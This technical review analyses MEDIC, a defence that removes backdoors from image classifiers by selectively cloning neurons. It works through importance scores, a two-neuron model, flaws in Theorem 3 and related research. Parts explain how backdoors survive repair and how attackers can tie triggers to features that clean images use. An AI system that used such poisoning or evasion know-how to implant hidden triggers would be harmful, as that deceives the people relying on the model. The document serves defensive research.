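Proving that cloning needs less data than distillation requires an upper bound for cloning and a lower bound for distillation. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) proves a result of this form, but it compares a student with the teacher it learns from. In an artificial task where only $k$ of $d$ input coordinates matter, the teacher needs at least on the order of $d^{k-1}$ samples. For a fixed $k$, the number of samples the student needs grows only as a power of $d$ that does not depend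 on $k$.

Bounds of the type that Xu and colleagues use also tend to be very loose for deep networks. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) explain in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that a bound over all the networks an architecture can express is vacuous, because some of those networks memorise noise. Restricting the family to networks that training produces does not always help. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) construct cases in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* where every such network has a test error below a small $\epsilon$, yet the best bound of this kind on that error is above $1-\epsilon$. For MEDIC, the last term of the regret bound is 0.13 with 1,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, before any complexity term is added.

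The classical bound also requires a family that is fixed before the data are drawn, but the argument for a small family here depends on training the clone to match its teacher on the clean images themselves. Leroux and colleagues describe newer bounds for families that depend on the data. Most add a term for the strength of that dependence, and some instead assume that training is stable. The MEDIC bound includes neither the term nor the assumption, so a close match on the clean set does not by itself justify the lower complexity.

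The experiments support the claim more directly. Xu and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 model with a clean-label backdoor using different amounts of data. With 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images, cloning lost almost no clean accuracy, while distillation and training from scratch both lost a noticeable amount. They estimate that training from scratch needs at least ten times as much data as cloning. In tests on five attacks, doubling the clean set from 5% to 10% raised the clones' accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points, so 5% was enough to recover most of the accuracy.

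Research on compressing networks with very few images also supports internal matching, though not necessarily at every layer. In *Compressing Models with Few Samples*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) removed about 30% of the weights from an ImageNet classifier with 73.3% accuracy, then retrained the rest. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

| What the student matches | 50 images | 3,000 images |
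|---|---|---|
| Labels | 39.0 | 61.0 |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 44.5 | 59.3 |
| Activations, layer by layer | 56.2 | 65.2 |
| Activations of one late layer | 64.1 | 68.4 |

Internal matching had its largest advantage with the fewest images. Matching layer by layer did worse than matching a single late layer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to small errors accumulating from one layer to the next. MEDIC may suffer less from this because it trains all layers together. A larger difference is that these students kept the teacher's weights that remained after pruning, while MEDIC starts training from scratch. In *Practical Network Acceleration with Tiny Sets*, Wang and Wu (2023) prove that feature matching makes the learned weights less variable than training on labels does. Their proof assumes that retraining a pruned network is a nearly convex problem, with a single minimum, and they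 found that this does not hold for training from scratch.

Studies of ordinary distillation disagree about how well feature matching works. *A Controlled Study* compared FitNets, an early method that matches intermediate features, with logit distillation in 15 paired runs, and FitNets had lower accuracy in all of them. Some students matched the intended features without becoming more accurate. In *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, however, Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy by up to 15% over standard approaches by training all but the student's final classifier on feature losses alone and carefully choosing which teacher layers to use. Both studies used students of several designs, so neither tests the exact neuron-to-neuron alignment that MEDIC relies on.

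### The cost of a faithful copy

Without importance weights, MEDIC lowered the average ASR of the nine backdoored models from roughly 89% to about 36%. Training a new network on clean images therefore removed much of the backdoor behaviour, but far from all of it. Hong and colleagues distilled students on clean images using only the teacher's outputs, and those students had ASRs of at most 17.8%. The attacks and networks differed, but the comparison suggests that matching every neuron can carry over more of a backdoor than matching only outputs.

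Xu and colleagues expected this, because a faithful clone tends to end up with the teacher's weights. Suppose a layer in the clone receives the same inputs as its counterpart in the teacher. If the clean images vary those inputs in every direction, only the teacher's weights satisfy all the equations, so the clone also copies the response to the trigger. If the trigger pushes the inputs in a direction that clean images never do, the equations don't determine the clone's response to it. Real clean images probably vary the inputs strongly in some of the relevant directions and hardly at all in others, which would explain why backdoors partly survive.

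Copying can pass on a backdoor even when it does not cover every neuron. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, a student that matched only the teacher's final features inherited the backdoor, and a classifier built on it had an attack success rate of 69.04%.

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a defence for malware classifiers, uses this effect deliberately. It trains a fresh network on clean data while matching the mean and variance of each layer's activations to values stored in the backdoored model. The backdoored model recorded those values while training on clean and poisoned files, so Nguyen and colleagues expect the match to rebuild the backdoor in the fresh network. They use that network only to find the neurons that matter most for the reconstruction, then fine-tune the original model while periodically reversing the updates to those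 neurons. This lowered the ASR from about 99% to 15–18% on a set of Windows programs. The result supports their reasoning only indirectly, because this is the ASR of the repaired model, not of the fresh network.

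## Scoring neurons by activation strength and output influence

MEDIC lets the clone ignore some of the teacher's neurons by varying the importance weight $w_i(x)$ in the cloning loss. Xu and colleagues call a neuron important for an image if its activation on that image is far from its usual value and it has a large effect on the classification. MEDIC scores these two conditions separately and then combines the scores, using only the teacher and a labelled clean image.

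### The activation score

MEDIC measures how far a neuron's activation lies from its mean $\mu_i$, in standard deviations, and converts the result into a score with a softmax:

$$d_i(x) = \frac{|f_i^*(x) - \mu_i|}{\sigma_i}, \qquad a_i(x) = \frac{e^{\tau d_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\tau d_j(x)}}$$

The scores of the $m$ neurons add up to one, and the sharpness $\tau$ sets how unevenly they are spread. At $\tau = 0$ every neuron scores $1/m$, and as $\tau$ grows, the score of the neuron with the largest deviation approaches one. Xu and colleagues call $\tau$ a temperature, but raising it has the opposite effect to raising the temperature in ordinary distillation.

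They write that they would ideally select only the neuron with the largest deviation, but use a softmax to keep the loss differentiable. That reason is doubtful because the teacher is frozen, so its scores are constant while the clone trains. A clearer advantage of the softmax is that it gives the clone more than one activation to match per image, since a single activation would be far too little to determine the clone's weights.

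Because of the absolute value, an unusually low activation counts as much as an unusually high one. This makes sense for classification, since a neuron that normally responds to red also provides information when it is inactive on a blue sign. Subtracting the mean also distinguishes MEDIC from Fine-Pruning, which ranks channels by their average activation. In MEDIC, a neuron that is nearly inactive on clean images can have the same activation score as one that activates strongly on all of them.

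If the mean and standard deviation come from the clean set, dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes every neuron's squared deviations average exactly one over that set. The activation score therefore cannot show that a neuron is generally inactive on clean images, only which images produce activations that are unusual for that neuron. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

Neurons that seldom respond to clean images can even get very high scores. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on one clean image in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.03, so on that one image it deviates by about 32 standard deviations and gets nearly all of the activation score. Such large deviations should be less common in MEDIC, which uses activations from before the ReLU, where they vary more smoothly.

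The scores also depend on which images the means and standard deviations come from. Xu and colleagues point out that networks with batch normalisation, a layer that standardises activations during training, already store these statistics. In a backdoored model, the stored values may reflect triggered training images as well as clean ones. If a trigger neuron outputs 10 on the triggered tenth of the training images and close to 0 on the rest, its stored mean is 1 and its stored standard deviation is about 3. On a typical clean image, it then deviates from the mean by only a third of a standard deviation, compared with about one standard deviation if the statistics come from the clean set. The stored values would therefore help MEDIC ignore this neuron, but the published procedure estimates the statistics from the clean set.

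### The influence score

A neuron can respond strongly to an image without affecting the answer, for example because it detects the sky behind a road sign. The influence score uses the gradient of the teacher's classification loss $\ell$ with respect to each activation. Raw gradients are hard to compare across neurons with different ranges, so MEDIC defines a normalised activation $h_i = f_i^*/\sigma_i$. Since $f_i^* = \sigma_i h_i$, the chain rule gives

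$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} = \sigma_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_i^*}, \qquad b_i(x) = \frac{e^{\tau g_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\tau g_j(x)}}$$

The scaled gradient $g_i$ estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's activation rose by one standard deviation. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 and a raw gradient of 0.05, and another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a raw gradient of 2. The raw gradients make the second neuron look 40 times as influential. After scaling, the values are 0.5 and 0.2, so a typical change in the first neuron's activation has the larger estimated effect on the loss.

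Scaling the gradient by the standard deviation also makes $g_i$ independent of the channel's arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a channel's output by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten changes no predictions. The standard deviation rises tenfold and the raw gradient falls tenfold, so $g_i$ stays the same. The deviation $d_i$ does not change either, so an attacker cannot hide a neuron or make it stand out just by rescaling it.

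The gradient describes only small changes, so it is zero along any path through a ReLU that outputs zero. This helps the defender when a trigger neuron is dormant on clean images, because the gradient does not reflect what the neuron would do if the trigger activated it. But a neuron whose inactivity is informative can also have a large deviation and no measured influence.

### Combining the scores

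The importance weight is the square root of the product of the two scores:

$$w_i(x) = \sqrt{a_i(x)\, b_i(x)}$$

Xu and colleagues describe this as a soft version of the logical "and". The weight is 1 if both scores are 1, and 0 if either score is 0. The square root keeps the weights on the same scale as the scores. At $\tau = 0$, for example, both scores are $1/m$ and so is the weight, which gives unselective cloning. Without the square root, each weight would be $1/m^2$, and the cloning loss would almost vanish in a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

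A made-up network with four neurons shows how the calculation works.

| Neuron | Deviation $d_i$ | Scaled gradient $g_i$ | $a_i$ at τ = 1 | $b_i$ at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

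Neuron 1 meets both conditions. On a right-turn sign, it might detect the bend in the arrow. Neuron 2 responds strongly but hardly affects the answer, like the sky detector. Neuron 3 could change the answer, but its activation on this image is close to its average. Neuron 4 meets neither condition. At $\tau = 1$, the clone still has to match all four to some extent, and neuron 1 counts about four times as much as neuron 4. At $\tau = 5$, it counts about 750 times as much, so the clone's values for the other three are almost unconstrained.

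Writing out the softmaxes shows that the combination is less strict than an "and". The two exponentials multiply, so their exponents add:

$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{\tau (d_i + g_i)/2}}{\sqrt{\sum_j e^{\tau d_j}\,\sum_j e^{\tau g_j}}}$$

The denominator is the same for every neuron, so the ranking depends only on the sum $d_i + g_i$. A large deviation can therefore make up for having no influence. If the example had a fifth neuron with a deviation of 3.5 and a gradient of zero, its weight at $\tau = 5$ would be nearly six times that of neuron 1, although small changes in it would not affect the loss. Neuron 2 outranks neuron 3 for the same reason. Deviations of two or three are common, but a single element of a feature map rarely has a scaled gradient close to that large, so under the printed formulas the deviation will often determine the ranking.

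The weights also add up to less than one unless the two sets of scores are identical. In the example, the total is 0.94 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.85 at $\tau = 5$. If the largest deviation and the largest gradient belong to different neurons, the total approaches zero as $\tau$ grows. The cloning loss then has little effect, so the clone learns that image mainly from its label.

### Why each image gets its own weights

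Pruning either keeps or deletes a neuron for all inputs, whereas MEDIC weights the neurons separately for each clean image. One reason Xu and colleagues give is that a neuron may serve both the real task and the backdoor. In that case, MEDIC copies the neuron's behaviour on the clean images where the neuron matters, without having to keep or delete it entirely.

The other reason, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with a traffic sign, is that neurons with little importance for one image may be important for another. They compared the teacher's activations on a right-turn sign with and without the yellow polygon, and found a region of the feature map where the two differed strongly. The neurons in that region had low importance weights on the clean sign, so the clone did not have to match them. A fixed list would either force the clone to match these neurons on the right-turn sign or leave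 it without their useful behaviour on images where they are important.

Averaging a neuron's deviation over all images can hide its importance to one class. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on images of one class out of ten and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so it deviates by 3 standard deviations on its own class and 0.33 on the others, an average of 0.6. A second neuron outputs 1 on half of all images and 0 on the rest, so it always deviates by 1 standard deviation. A fixed ranking by average deviation would put the second neuron first, even though the first may be the main evidence for its class. Weighting the neurons separately for each image puts the first neuron ahead on the class it detects and behind on the others.

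Even with separate weights, a neuron's behaviours are not independent, because the clone uses the same filter weights for every image. Learning to match a shared neuron on one image therefore also affects how that neuron responds to other images, including triggered ones.

### The sign and size of the gradient

Xu and colleagues write that they use the magnitude of the gradient, but their formula for the influence score contains no absolute value. A negative gradient means that raising the neuron's activation lowers the loss, so the neuron supports the correct answer. The printed formula therefore gives the lowest influence scores to the neurons that support the correct answer most strongly. If the gradient of neuron 1 were −0.8, its weight at $\tau = 5$ would stay at 0.81 with the absolute value but fall to 0.03 without it, below neuron 2's weight of 0.07. A dormant trigger neuron with a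 gradient of zero would also get a higher influence score than every neuron with a negative gradient. The description in words fits the method's purpose better, so the printed formula probably omits the absolute value by mistake.

The gradient also depends on the teacher's confidence. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the teacher assigns to that class. The gradients for the other logits add up to $1-p$. Every gradient further back in the network comes from these by the chain rule, so they all shrink as $p$ approaches 1. Other things being equal, they are 50 times smaller at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$.

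Small gradients make the influence scores nearly equal. If all four gradients in the example were 50 times smaller, the influence scores at $\tau = 5$ would lie between 0.24 and 0.26. Neuron 1's weight would fall to 0.49 and neuron 2's would rise to 0.14, which is more than a quarter of neuron 1's weight instead of a twentieth. The selection would then depend almost entirely on the activation score. Small gradients are likely to be common in practice, because Xu and colleagues took their clean images from the CIFAR-10 training set, where a trained classifier tends to be confident.

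On images that the teacher misclassifies, the gradients are large and the influence score is most selective, even though these are the images on which the teacher is least worth copying. Dividing each image's gradients by a measure of their overall size would remove the dependence on confidence. The example command that Xu and colleagues released with their code turns on an option called "norml2". The name suggests some normalisation, but it is unclear from the accompanying instructions what the option normalises, and so whether the code scales gradients this way.

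It is also unclear whether the softmax covers the whole network or each layer separately. The paper's formulas combine all $m$ neurons into one list, so a neuron's weight depends on the scores of neurons in other layers. If the leading neurons in one layer deviate by one standard deviation more than those in another, and their gradients are equal, they get about 12 times the weight at $\tau = 5$. Some layers could then go almost unmatched. A separate softmax in each layer would prevent this. The released instructions describe the method as "layer-wise cloning", which may mean that each layer has its own softmax or only that the loss compares activations at many layers. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* instead weights whole layers according to how much information each layer's output shares with the network's final features.

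### How sharpness changes the result

Xu and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 8.5% for cloning with importance weights, compared with about 36% for unselective cloning. Selecting neurons therefore accounts for about a third of MEDIC's total reduction in ASR. The rest comes from other parts of the method, including starting from fresh weights and training on clean images.

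Xu and colleagues also raised the sharpness step by step from $\tau = 0$. The attack success rate fell by up to 70 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by at most 4 points at $\tau = 5$. A 70-point drop cannot be typical, because the average attack success rate was only 36% without selection.

As a rough estimate, if the deviations follow a normal distribution and all influence scores are equal, half of the total weight falls on the 37% of neurons with the largest deviations at $\tau = 1$, and on about 1% of neurons at $\tau = 5$. In a network with a few hundred thousand neurons, 1% is still thousands of activations per image, which may be why clean accuracy falls so little. The selected neurons also change from image to image, so the clone has to match many more of them over the whole clean set.

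Under the same assumptions, the total weight in such a network drops from 1 at $\tau = 0$ to roughly 0.1 at $\tau = 5$. Raising the sharpness therefore also weakens the cloning loss relative to the classification loss, unless $\lambda$ rises too. This may explain why Xu and colleagues got their best results by raising $\tau$ and $\lambda$ together. It also makes the sharpness experiment harder to interpret, because part of the fall in ASR may come from copying less overall. Holding the total weight constant would separate the effect of sharpness from the effect of copying less.

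In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues adjusted $\tau$ until MEDIC's clean accuracy was similar to that of other repair methods. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could use a similar rule, raising $\tau$ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. This is safer than choosing $\lambda$ by clean accuracy alone because it tends to remove more of the backdoor. However, the defender has to hold out some clean images to measure accuracy, which reduces an already small training set.

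### Testing each score alone

To test whether both scores are necessary, Xu and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 model using the activation score alone, the influence score alone, and both together. The model had a clean-label backdoor, which an attacker plants by altering images of the target class so that a classifier gets them wrong, then adding a small square. During training, the square becomes a more reliable clue to the class than the altered image. Xu and colleagues tried values of $\tau$ from 1 to 7, with five runs at each setting, and plotted ASR against clean accuracy.

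The combined scores gave the best trade-off between the two. One of the single scores left much more of the backdoor than the other, but the paper's text is inconsistent about which. It names the influence score as the weaker one, then explains the poor result by saying that benign and backdoor features are active at the same time and that adding the influence score excludes the backdoor features. This explanation makes sense only if the weaker clones used the activation score alone, so that reading is more likely.

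The mathematics also supports that reading, since dividing by the standard deviation puts trigger neurons and ordinary neurons on the same scale. In Xu and colleagues' two-neuron model, the benign and compromised neurons have similar activation scores, and the influence score separates them. But if the influence score worked well alone on a real network, its softmax cannot have been nearly flat, as it would be with very small gradients. Either enough clean images produced large gradients, or the code rescales the gradients in a way that the printed formula does not show. The experiment covers only one attack, so the relative value of the two scores may differ for others.

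### Other network designs

The best sharpness depends on the network. Xu and colleagues planted the BadNets backdoor in three CIFAR-10 classifiers, a VGG-11, a MobileNet and a ResNet, and cloned each at several values of $\tau$. MEDIC could lower the ASR below 5% in all three, but the MobileNet lost clean accuracy faster than the others as $\tau$ rose.

They do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the same $\tau$ selects a different share of neurons in each network, depending on how extreme the deviations and gradients are. MobileNet is also compact and filters each channel separately before mixing them, so it may have fewer spare channels to compensate for those the clone fails to match. In either case, a defender cannot assume that $\tau = 5$ will suit a new architecture.

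The low attack success rates are weaker evidence that the scores work equally well in every architecture, because BadNets was among the easiest backdoors in the study to remove. Fine-tuning alone lowered its attack success rate to 3.2% on the Wide ResNet used in the main experiments. A harder backdoor, such as the clean-label one, would have been a clearer test of whether neuron selection works in a VGG or a MobileNet.

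## Why selective copying should leave the backdoor behind

Xu and colleagues give several explanations, often in the same passage, for why MEDIC removes backdoors. The clone does not copy neurons that matter only to the trigger. It starts from random weights, which contain no backdoor, and it trains on clean images, where nothing links the trigger to the target class. These explanations rest on different assumptions, so one can hold where another fails. For example, a student distilled from the teacher's outputs starts from random weights and trains on clean data, but this method does not select neurons. Fine-Pruning does select neurons, but it keeps the attacker's weights.

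### Leaving out the trigger's neurons

The argument for selective copying depends on the backdoor running through neurons that matter little on clean images. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* measures this in ImageNet classifiers. It takes the four channels that contribute most to the target class's logit on triggered images, then ranks them against ordinary channels by their activity and contribution on 20,000 clean images. These channels ranked between the 1st and 21st percentiles for four attacks with artificial triggers, and at the 28th and 79th for two attacks whose triggers already occur in clean images.

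Artificial triggers therefore tend to use channels that matter little on clean images. But two of the four attacks used channels about a fifth of the way up the ranking, so those channels matter somewhat on clean images, and a clone may copy part of what they do. An attacker can also increase this overlap on purpose. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that existing defences are especially weak against backdoors with low "orthogonality", where the backdoor and the real task change the weights in similar directions during training.

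The argument also has a gap. A low importance weight only removes a constraint on a neuron in the clone and does not switch the neuron off, so the neuron can take on whatever behaviour the rest of training produces. Xu and colleagues compare this to solving for the same unknowns with fewer equations, which tends to give a different solution, but a different solution can still contain the backdoor.

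Selection alone could not remove the backdoor. If the clone started as an exact copy of the teacher, all its activations would already match the teacher's, so the cloning loss would be zero whatever the importance weights were. The backdoor would stay unless the classification loss happened to disturb it.

### Starting without the backdoor

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, show why the starting weights matter. They fine-tuned models with four different backdoors, using all the clean data they had so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. They then followed a straight line from the backdoored weights $\theta_0$ through the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and on to twice the distance:

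$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + t\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

Between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, the loss on clean images fell. The "backdoor loss", which is low when the model gives triggered images the attacker's label, stayed low for most attacks, though not for BadNets. Slightly beyond $t = 1$, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the ASR fell, with little harm to clean performance. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

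Wei and colleagues explain this by assuming that the backdoored weights sit at a local minimum of the backdoor loss $L_b$. The gradient is zero there, so the first term that matters is quadratic:

$$L_b(\theta_t) - L_b(\theta_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_b$ at $\theta_0$. If $\theta_0$ is a minimum of $L_b$, the right-hand side cannot be negative. Where it is positive, it grows with the square of the distance from $\theta_0$, but some directions may be flat, making it zero, and the approximation holds only near $\theta_0$. Moving away from the attacker's weights therefore makes removal more likely but does not ensure it. For example, scaling up all the weights of the final layer moves them a long way but leaves every predicted class the same.

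The defence that Wei and colleagues built on this result pushes the weights away from their starting point while keeping the clean loss low. They apply the push to only a few layers, because moving the weights too far can make the network lose its general ability and overfit the small clean set. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) faces the same trade-off. It replaces some of the teacher's weights with random ones and then distils on clean images. Randomising the same share of every layer broke the link between trigger and target but also destroyed much of what the network had learned about clean images, so the method uses a different share for each layer. MEDIC randomises all the weights and relies on cloning to restore the lost ability.

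Starting from random weights keeps the backdoor out only if training does not put it back. Unselective cloning also starts from random weights, yet it left an average attack success rate of about 36%.

### Training without the trigger

If no clean image contains the trigger, the classification loss never strengthens a link between the trigger and the target label. But the clone can still learn the link, as in ordinary distillation, if clean images produce the same response as the trigger or if the teacher's activations on those images contain traces of it.

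Artificial triggers seem to avoid both problems. In the ImageNet tests in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, their ASRs in the student were below 1%, compared with 95 to 99% for patterns found in clean images. In another test with 50 ImageNet classes, the natural-pattern backdoors had ASRs of at least 95% in the student when the distillation images included the target class, and 0% when they did not. This fits the argument, but it may also be because a student that never sees the target class seldom predicts it.

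A defender cannot easily check that a clean set is free of triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats. A classifier trained on data that included these photographs then tended to label other images "cat" when a hat was added. If the cats in a trusted dataset happened to wear hats, a model could learn the same link without any attacker. The researchers conclude that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack, because without such an assumption a trigger can look just like a rare natural feature.

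Xu and colleagues use this argument to explain a result that selection cannot. They optimised one trigger to activate the neurons that MEDIC considers important, and MEDIC still removed the backdoor. They argue that because the trigger was absent from the clean data, the clone connected only the neurons' benign functions to the output.

Training on clean data should not create the link, but it does not weaken an existing one either, so a network that starts with the link may keep it. The argument from clean data therefore depends heavily on the argument from fresh weights.

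### A model with two neurons

Xu and colleagues study the effect of the starting weights in a model small enough to solve by hand. A classifier answers $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the activations of two neurons. On clean inputs with the label $y = +1$,

$$z_1 \sim U(0.1,\, 1), \qquad z_2 \sim U(0,\, 0.1)$$

where $U(a, b)$ means that all values between $a$ and $b$ are equally likely. Inputs with the label $-1$ have the same distributions with the signs reversed. Both neurons reveal the label, but $z_1$ does so much more strongly.

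The attacker wants the model to classify positive inputs as negative, and has a trigger that sets one of the two activations to a constant $k > 0$. If the constant were negative, the input would resemble an ordinary negative one, and any accurate model would be expected to misclassify it.

Suppose the teacher classifies all clean inputs correctly. Positive inputs can have $z_2$ close to zero, so $w_1$ must be positive. The tightest constraint on $w_2$ comes from positive inputs with $z_1 = 0.1$ and $z_2 = 0.1$, where a correct answer requires

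$$0.1\,w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_2 \ge -w_1$$

A trigger that sets $z_1$ to $k$ cannot work reliably. If $z_2$ is close to zero, the score is about $w_1 k$, which is still positive. If $k$ is at least 0.1, the attack fails on every positive input, because $w_1 k + w_2 z_2 \ge w_1(k - z_2) \ge 0$. The trigger must therefore set $z_2$ to $k$, and the attack succeeds when

$$w_1 z_1 + w_2 k < 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_2 < -\frac{w_1 z_1}{k}$$

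This makes $w_2$ negative, although on clean inputs a positive $z_2$ is evidence for the positive class. Making $w_2$ too negative would hurt clean accuracy, so the attacker must compensate with a large $k$. For the weakest positive inputs, with $z_1 = 0.1$, the two bounds on $w_2$ together require $k > 0.1$, the condition Xu and colleagues derive.

That condition is enough for the attack to succeed on only the weakest inputs. With $w_2 = -w_1$ and $k = 0.5$, the attack succeeds on 44% of positive inputs. To succeed on all of them, $k$ must be at least 1, ten times the largest clean value of $z_2$. An attacker willing to misclassify 2.8% of clean inputs can set $w_2 = -2w_1$, which lowers the required $k$ to 0.5. All of these cases assume a trigger that can push a neuron well outside its normal range.

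### How MEDIC would score the two neurons

The standard deviations over clean inputs follow from the distributions:

$$\sigma_1 = \sqrt{\frac{1^3 - 0.1^3}{3 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.61, \qquad \sigma_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{3}} \approx 0.058$$

Xu and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w \cdot z)$, which is zero once an input is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Below that margin, its gradient with respect to $z_i$ has size $|w_i|$, so the scaled gradients are $0.61\,|w_1|$ and $0.058\,|w_2|$. Clean accuracy requires $|w_2|$ to be at most $w_1$, so the compromised neuron's scaled gradient is less than a tenth of the other neuron's. With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and a sharpness of 5, the influence scores are 0.94 and 0.06.

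This supports the influence score beyond the chosen numbers, because the attacker needs a neuron that varies little on clean inputs, and multiplying by the standard deviation lowers the score of such neurons. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) cites a related proof that, when clean data is normally distributed, a backdoor works best in the direction of smallest variance.

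The activation score does not separate the two neurons, whose average deviations are 0.90 and 0.87 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues conclude that with high enough sharpness, the combined importance approaches 1 for the strong neuron and 0 for the compromised one, but with these weights this is false for about 20% of clean inputs. The ranking depends on the sum of the deviation and the scaled gradient, so the compromised neuron ranks first when its deviation exceeds the strong neuron's by more than 0.55. On those inputs, raising the sharpness gives the compromised neuron even more weight.

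The calculation also needs the absolute value that is missing from the printed influence formula. Without it, the scaled gradients on positive inputs are $-0.61$ and $+0.058$, and the compromised neuron gets the higher influence score.

### What Theorem 3 proves

Xu and colleagues then train a new classifier on the same two activations. Its loss combines the hinge loss with a cloning term, where $w'$ stands for the teacher's weights:

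$$\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w \cdot z) + \lambda\,(w' \cdot z - w \cdot z)^2$$

According to their Theorem 3, cloning always removes the backdoor if $\lambda$ is small enough.

The argument is simplest without the cloning term. The classifier starts at $w = 0$, and each training step changes $w_2$ in proportion to $y z_2$, which is never negative on clean inputs, so $w_2$ never falls below zero. The same holds for $w_1$. Setting $z_2$ to a positive $k$ can therefore only raise the score of a positive input, and the attack fails.

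Fine-tuning offers no such protection. For example, a teacher with $w' = (20, -10)$ has a backdoor that works on every positive input when $k$ exceeds 2. This teacher classifies all clean inputs with a margin of at least 1, so the hinge loss and its gradient are both zero, and fine-tuning on clean data does not change the weights.

The cloning term complicates matters because it can pull $w_2$ towards the teacher's negative value. Theorem 3 limits $\lambda$ to prevent this, but the printed limit cannot be right:

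$$\lambda \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[1 - y\,w \cdot z > 0]\; y z}{(z \cdot z)\, w'_2}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for inputs that are still below the margin and 0 for the rest. For the second neuron, $y z_2$ is positive and $w'_2$ is negative, so the right-hand side is negative and no positive $\lambda$ satisfies the condition. The numerator is also a vector where the formula needs a number. Following the proof's reasoning for $w_2$ alone gives a usable version:

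$$\lambda \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[1 - y\,w \cdot z > 0]\,|z_2|\big]}{2\,|w'_2|\,\mathbb{E}[z_2^2]}$$

For a teacher with $w' = (1, -1)$, this limit is 7.5 at the start of training. It tightens as more inputs reach the margin and drop out of the numerator. It also ignores the correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$, which both follow the label. Minimising the full loss for this teacher puts the real threshold at about 4.2. With a smaller $\lambda$, the clone ends up with a positive $w_2$ and no backdoor. With $\lambda = 10$, $w_2$ settles near $-0.6$, and a trigger with $k = 1.1$ still works on about 60% of positive inputs, compared with all of them for the teacher. (MEDIC also uses $\lambda = 10$, but its loss has a different scale.)

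For the more confident teacher, with $w' = (20, -10)$, no positive $\lambda$ is safe if training lasts long enough. Only the teacher's own weights make both parts of the loss zero, so a clone that starts from zero will eventually reach them and recover the backdoor. This may take a long time because $z_2$ varies so little. Under plain gradient descent, the slowest part of the cloning error shrinks nearly 300 times more slowly than the fastest. Stopping early could therefore keep the backdoor out, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

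Neuron selection plays no role in Theorem 3. The cloning term compares only the final outputs and has no importance weights, and the new classifier takes $z_1$ and $z_2$ as given, so the compromised neuron is copied regardless. Any protection comes from starting at zero and keeping the cloning term weak. The safest setting is $\lambda = 0$, which amounts to training on clean labels alone. The theorem gives a reason to prefer a fresh start over fine-tuning, but the argument for selecting neurons depends on the separate calculation of influence scores and on experiments.

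### What clean data leaves undecided

In the two-neuron model, clean inputs vary enough to determine both weights. The opposite extreme is a direction $u$ in which clean inputs do not vary at all, so that $u \cdot x = 0$ for every clean input $x$. For a linear model with weights $w$ and any number $c$,

$$(w + c\,u) \cdot x = w \cdot x$$

All these models agree on clean inputs. But if $u$ has length 1, a trigger that adds $\alpha u$ to the input changes the output by an extra $c\alpha$. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single poisoned training example can implant a backdoor in a linear model. They also prove that if the example lies in such a direction, the poisoned model behaves identically to a clean one on clean data.

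No amount of clean data can then show which value of $c$ is safe. Training on clean data also leaves $c$ unchanged, because each gradient step adds multiples of clean inputs to the weights, and these have no component along $u$. Fine-tuning therefore keeps the attacker's $c$, while a new model keeps its initial value, which is zero or a small random number. Deep networks are less predictable because changes in earlier layers also affect how later layers respond to the trigger.

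*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem for functions that answer 0 or 1. An attacker replaces a function with one that differs from it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, including the trigger. If the attacker could choose any trigger, the original and the replacement would be interchangeable, so no defender could tell them apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original function.

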